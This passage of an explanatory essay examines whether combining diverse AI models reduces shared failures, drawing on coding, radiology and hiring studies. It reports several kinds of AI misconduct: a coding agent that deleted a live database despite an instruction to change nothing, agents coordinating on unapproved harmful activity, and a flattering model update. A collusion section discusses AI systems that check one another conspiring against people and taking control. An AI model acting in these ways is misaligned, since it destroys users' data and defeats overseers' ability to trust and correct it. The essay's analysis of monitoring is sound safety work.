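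Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a review of AI in software security, that uniform systems are attractive targets because an attack that defeats one copy defeats them all. This risk matters most if the attacker wants to disable every hospital. But a thief who needs only one way into one network may prefer a victim that runs five different models, since a flaw in any of them could be enough.

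### Programs written separately

Long before language models existed, engineers tested whether separately built systems fail independently. In the 1970s, software researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the programs on a million random test cases. The programmers hadn't communicated, but their programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

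Theorists had already predicted this, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Later theoretical work showed that deliberately different methods could do better than independent ones. Suppose one method fails on 20% of large inputs and another on 20% of small ones, and neither fails otherwise. If half the inputs are large, each method fails 10% of the time, but they never fail together.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding agents running 23 models and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 initial tests and went on to the million cases. In 429 of those cases, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

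Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. But one program failed on 10,469 cases, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so the improvement over a typical program was smaller than the drop from 387 to 131.

Most of the failures that remained after the vote seem to come from one bug. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains the points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 cases each, and no trio failed on more than 419. If all 18 failed on the same 419 cases,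 a random trio would include at least two of them 31% of the time and average 131 failures, exactly as Ron and colleagues found.

OpenAI's Codex was the only agent whose admitted programs never failed, so three Codex programs would have beaten the average mixed trio. But nobody could have known this from the initial tests, which all 48 programs had passed, so mixing agents protected against choosing a bad one.

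Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tried many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 12 models 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. A program or a vote counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test. They then measured how much of the possible gain a vote achieved:

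share of gain = (vote's reliability − members' average reliability) / (reliability if independent − members' average reliability)

Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Independent programs would have raised it to about 0.95, so the vote achieved 44% of the possible gain. The table shows this share for groups of five programs that all had something in common and for mixed groups.

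| What the five programs shared or varied | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference, even though one style asked for unconventional solutions. The gain from mixing depended heavily on which models were combined. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash together achieved 69% of the possible gain, while one pair of weak models did worse than the average of its two members.

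However, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, against 0.97 for the strongest pair. The panel did not include the largest commercial models, so a mix of today's best models might do better or worse. The calculation of what independent programs would achieve also treats all tests of the same type as equally hard, so some of the shortfall may just reflect difficult tests.

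Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most contained the same underlying mistake. An operator who counts only joint failures could therefore conclude that two programs are more independent than they are.

### Selecting a varied panel

Tieman and Markou tested whether their compression-based measure of diversity could help operators choose models. They picked the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five from their 38 models, measuring diversity only from the models' answers to unrelated open-ended requests. They then compared these groups with others whose members were about as accurate.

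| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Majority wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing models for diversity removed about one in ten wrong answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 2.17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning helped less. The gain also depended on the voting rule. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

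This is good evidence that operators can gain some independence by choosing diverse models, though not much. Tieman and Markou think the effect is modest partly because even models from 20 providers offer little diversity. They compared groups of models with similar groups, so their result doesn't show that a diverse panel beats the best single model.

In medicine, combining different models into a panel often doesn't improve safety. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and combined models into four panels of three. On average, all three members of a panel chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, which the researchers call synchronised failure. Three independent models that were each 80% accurate would all be wrong on only 0.8%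 of questions, even counting those where they chose different wrong options.

Letting the panels read passages from a radiology reference site didn't help, as the rate was 6.5% with them. Across all the tests, the majority vote was on average slightly less accurate than the panel's best member. Some of the synchronised failures probably come from hard questions, since all 34 models got one question wrong. But whatever the cause, a unanimous wrong answer is especially dangerous for a radiologist who relies on the panel.

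*More Agents, More Reliable?* by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Three models each read official web pages and listed the hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87 usable runs, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 90. The majority vote failed once in 90 runs, making it much safer than the Qwen model but no better than GPT-5-mini. With only nine chemicals, the test is too small to show whether the vote and GPT-5-mini differ in reliability.

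Tunctürk and colleagues point out that the software that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and the models produce a wrong majority with probability m, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)m

Adding more models cannot bring this below v. In their calculations, a vote counter that failed 5% of the time would have cancelled most of the vote's advantage over Gemini.

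In these tests, combining models mostly protected operators from having chosen a poor one. That is valuable to operators who can't tell which model is best for the job, or who expect the best model to change with the next release. Operators who have already found a clearly better model gain much less.

### Why vendor names are a poor guide

Buying models from different companies, the easiest way to seek independence, showed no sign of reducing shared errors on the radiology questions. Three models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek chose the same wrong answer on 7.0% of the questions, while three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen did so on 7.5%. With retrieved passages, the figures were 9.0% for the three companies' models and 5.5% for the Qwen models. The larger gap is only seven questions, too few to show that mixing companies made things worse.

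Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share:

- the data they learned from
- their base weights, or a teacher model
- their post-training and the tests their developers use
- their tools, prompts and search sources
- their method of checking work, such as a model's judgment or a mathematical proof
- the standard they check against, such as a written specification

Models from different vendors usually have different post-training, and perhaps different base weights. Changing vendors does little to reduce the overlap in web training data, and it has no effect on a search index or specification that both systems use. Two brands can also share base weights, as R1 and Cogito do. Competition may push rival models towards the same errors, if Roth's market argument is right.

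Professional standards can also fail to cover this. A widely used standard for checking software requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but Ghanem notes that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Ghanem also cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

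### What retraining can fix

An organisation that trains its own models could try to create variety by training several on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses when this succeeds. It defines the conjunctive error as the probability that all k models misclassify a particular person. If each model learned from a separate dataset and had a probability q of misclassifying that person, the conjunctive error would be qᵏ.

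With a single dataset, how much retraining helps depends on where the errors come from. It helps a great deal when they come from random choices made in training, such as the starting weights, because a model may get a person wrong in one run and right in the next. Cohen and colleagues prove that the conjunctive error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs if the training method is "replicable", meaning that with the same random choices it almost always produces the same model from different samples of data. Since the sample hardly affects the model, most errors must come from the random choices, which change with each run.

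Retraining on the same data doesn't help when the data lack relevant examples. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose qualifications look unusual, and the models learn from 1,000 past applicants. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the data include nobody from the group. If so, every model may reject the group's qualified members, however many times the developer retrains. With 5,000 past applicants, the chance that the group is missing falls to 0.7%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more applicants.

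Cohen and colleagues prove that some cases like this are unavoidable. Whatever the training method, a developer can need a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ) to reduce the conjunctive error to γ. Their theorems cover yes-or-no classifiers, not language models. But if the same distinction holds for language models, separately trained assistants will share the blind spots caused by gaps in the public web, and only new data will remove them.

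### The case for one shared model

Some people would rather improve one model than maintain several, because investigators then have only one model to examine and its owner has only one to repair. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o after the flattery update. If five companies' models had developed the same habit, each company would have had to notice it and find the cause in its own model. Hedden and Raghavan add that with several hiring algorithms, who gets a job also depends on how the algorithms interact and which firm hires first, so bias is harder to trace.

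A shared system can also combine varied estimates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, where each firm had its own imperfect estimate of every candidate's quality. They compared hiring when every firm used the same single estimate, when each used its own, and when all used the average of the estimates. The shared average led to the best hires. Separate estimates did nearly as well, and the single shared estimate did worst. Averaging lets every firm use what the firms collectively know, rather than only its own small part of it.

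The average did so well because the simulated errors were independent. Averaging does not remove shared errors, and models in a real panel often share so many that the effective number of models is below three. Someone also has to build and maintain every component of an ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of two hiring algorithms, one that uses a personality test and another that reads social media. The second source may add too little to a combined algorithm to justify its cost, so an ensemble that would match a polyculture in principle might never be built.

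They also discuss applicants who game an algorithm, improving their scores without improving their qualifications. Applicants have more reason to do this when every firm uses the same simple algorithm, because one trick works at all of them. If firms use different algorithms, an applicant can still target one firm. An average of many scores is harder to game, since a trick that raises one score has little effect on the average.

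Variety can also make each model less safe. Suppose a safety team can reduce a model's chance of a dangerous flaw from 10% to 2% if it works only on that model, but only to 8% if it divides its time among five models.

| | One well-tested model | Five less-tested models |
|---|---|---|
| All products flawed | 2% | 0.0003% |
| At least three flawed | 2% | 0.5% |
| At least one flawed | 2% | 34% |
| Expected share flawed | 2% | 8% |

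The five models are better for someone who needs at least one of them to work or who takes a majority vote. But each product is four times as likely to be flawed, so people who rely on a single product are worse off, as is anyone whom a single flawed model could harm. The disadvantage may be smaller in practice, because a team can reuse many tests. However, each extra model brings more updates and contracts, and operators who want variety may have to accept weaker models. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms did best with the most accurate models, even though those models' errors were more correlated.

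### Could varied systems collude?

Some researchers hope that very capable AI systems could check one another. For example, one could review another's plans and report anything dangerous. The usual objection is that the systems might collude against the people relying on them.

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that variety would make such collusion difficult. A plot to deceive people fails if one participant exposes it, so every system involved has to cooperate. Cooperation is harder to arrange among systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, especially if people limit what the systems can remember and say to each other. Drexler also argues that a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being an agent with goals of its own.

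Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubts that people could prevent cooperation among systems much smarter than they are. He argues that unless the systems' goals were almost exactly opposed, they could all gain by taking control and dividing the benefits. He also thinks they could predict one another's behavior well enough to make a deal, while people would understand them too poorly to take part. Drexler replies that preventing cooperation is too promising an approach to dismiss without something like a proof.

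Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepts that some of these might fail to cooperate, but asks what they could do to protect the world from stronger systems that somebody else builds months later. Drexler answers that the weaker systems could help people design and test defences in advance.

In the five-model example, if each system independently has a 90% chance of being honest, at least one will be honest 99.999% of the time, and one honest system is enough to expose a plot. Yudkowsky objects that the systems would not be independent, because the same incentive would apply to all of them. Different training data offer no protection if every system works out that it benefits from cooperating with the others. Having five systems also makes it more likely that at least one is dishonest, which increases the risk if a single dishonest system could do serious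 damage alone.

Nobody has tested whether diversity among models improves safety in the kind of systems Tieman and Markou discuss. They mention a 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. The hack is evidence that agents can do harm together, but there was no more diverse group to compare them with.

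### What operators can do

Operators can start by measuring how often their own systems fail together. Ghanem proposes a simple ratio for a model that writes code and another that reviews it:

ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws / reviewer's miss rate on flaws from other sources

If a reviewer misses 30% of the writer's bugs and 10% of bugs that people planted, the ratio of the two miss rates is 3. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is no worse at finding the writer's bugs than the planted ones. The planted bugs have to be about as hard to find as the writer's, or the ratio will reflect the difference in difficulty rather than a shared blind spot. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever either model changes, but argues from theory and hasn't tested the ratio in practice.

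Rare joint failures take many tests to find. If two models fail together on 1% of cases, an operator needs to test about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure. A clean result on 50 cases is therefore weak evidence that the models don't fail together.

The evidence for choosing models by their joint failures is better, though the gains are modest. Tieman and Markou's selection removed one in ten wrong answers. In the coding tests, the pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also gained the most from voting. Nogueira and colleagues sensibly advise testing the best single model before paying for several, since in their experiment the best model would have done better than the group.

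Operators can also give each model different evidence. He and Yu's simulated reviewers and Kohli's simulated market suggest this could help, but neither used real models. The radiology study tested real models, but it varied the quality of the evidence, not the number of sources. When clinicians wrote a short explanation for each question, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and errors that could seriously harm a patient fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so these figures are an upper limit. Still, Wind and colleagues found much larger differences between kinds of evidence than between families of models.

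Staged updates limit how many systems a faulty change can reach. An operator gives the new version to a small group first, or keeps one of two models on an older version for a while. The evidence for this is indirect. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But a small trial catches only problems that people notice quickly. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group, and those users liked it, so the trial missed the problem. Staging also delays urgent repairs for most users.

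Finally, operators can keep a fallback that doesn't depend on a language model. In software, this might be a program that checks memory use or a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. These tools don't share a model's blind spots for the problems they cover, though they can't detect mistakes in the specification itself. Ghanem also recommends deciding in advance which actions a system may take by itself, and limiting them to actions that people can undo. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to change nothing, and the company recovered the data from a backup.

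People are a less dependable fallback than they seem. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure. A pharmacist who sees the model's dose first may repeat its mistake, so it is better to work out the dose independently before looking. Pharmacists also need regular practice without the software, or they may not be able to take over when it fails.
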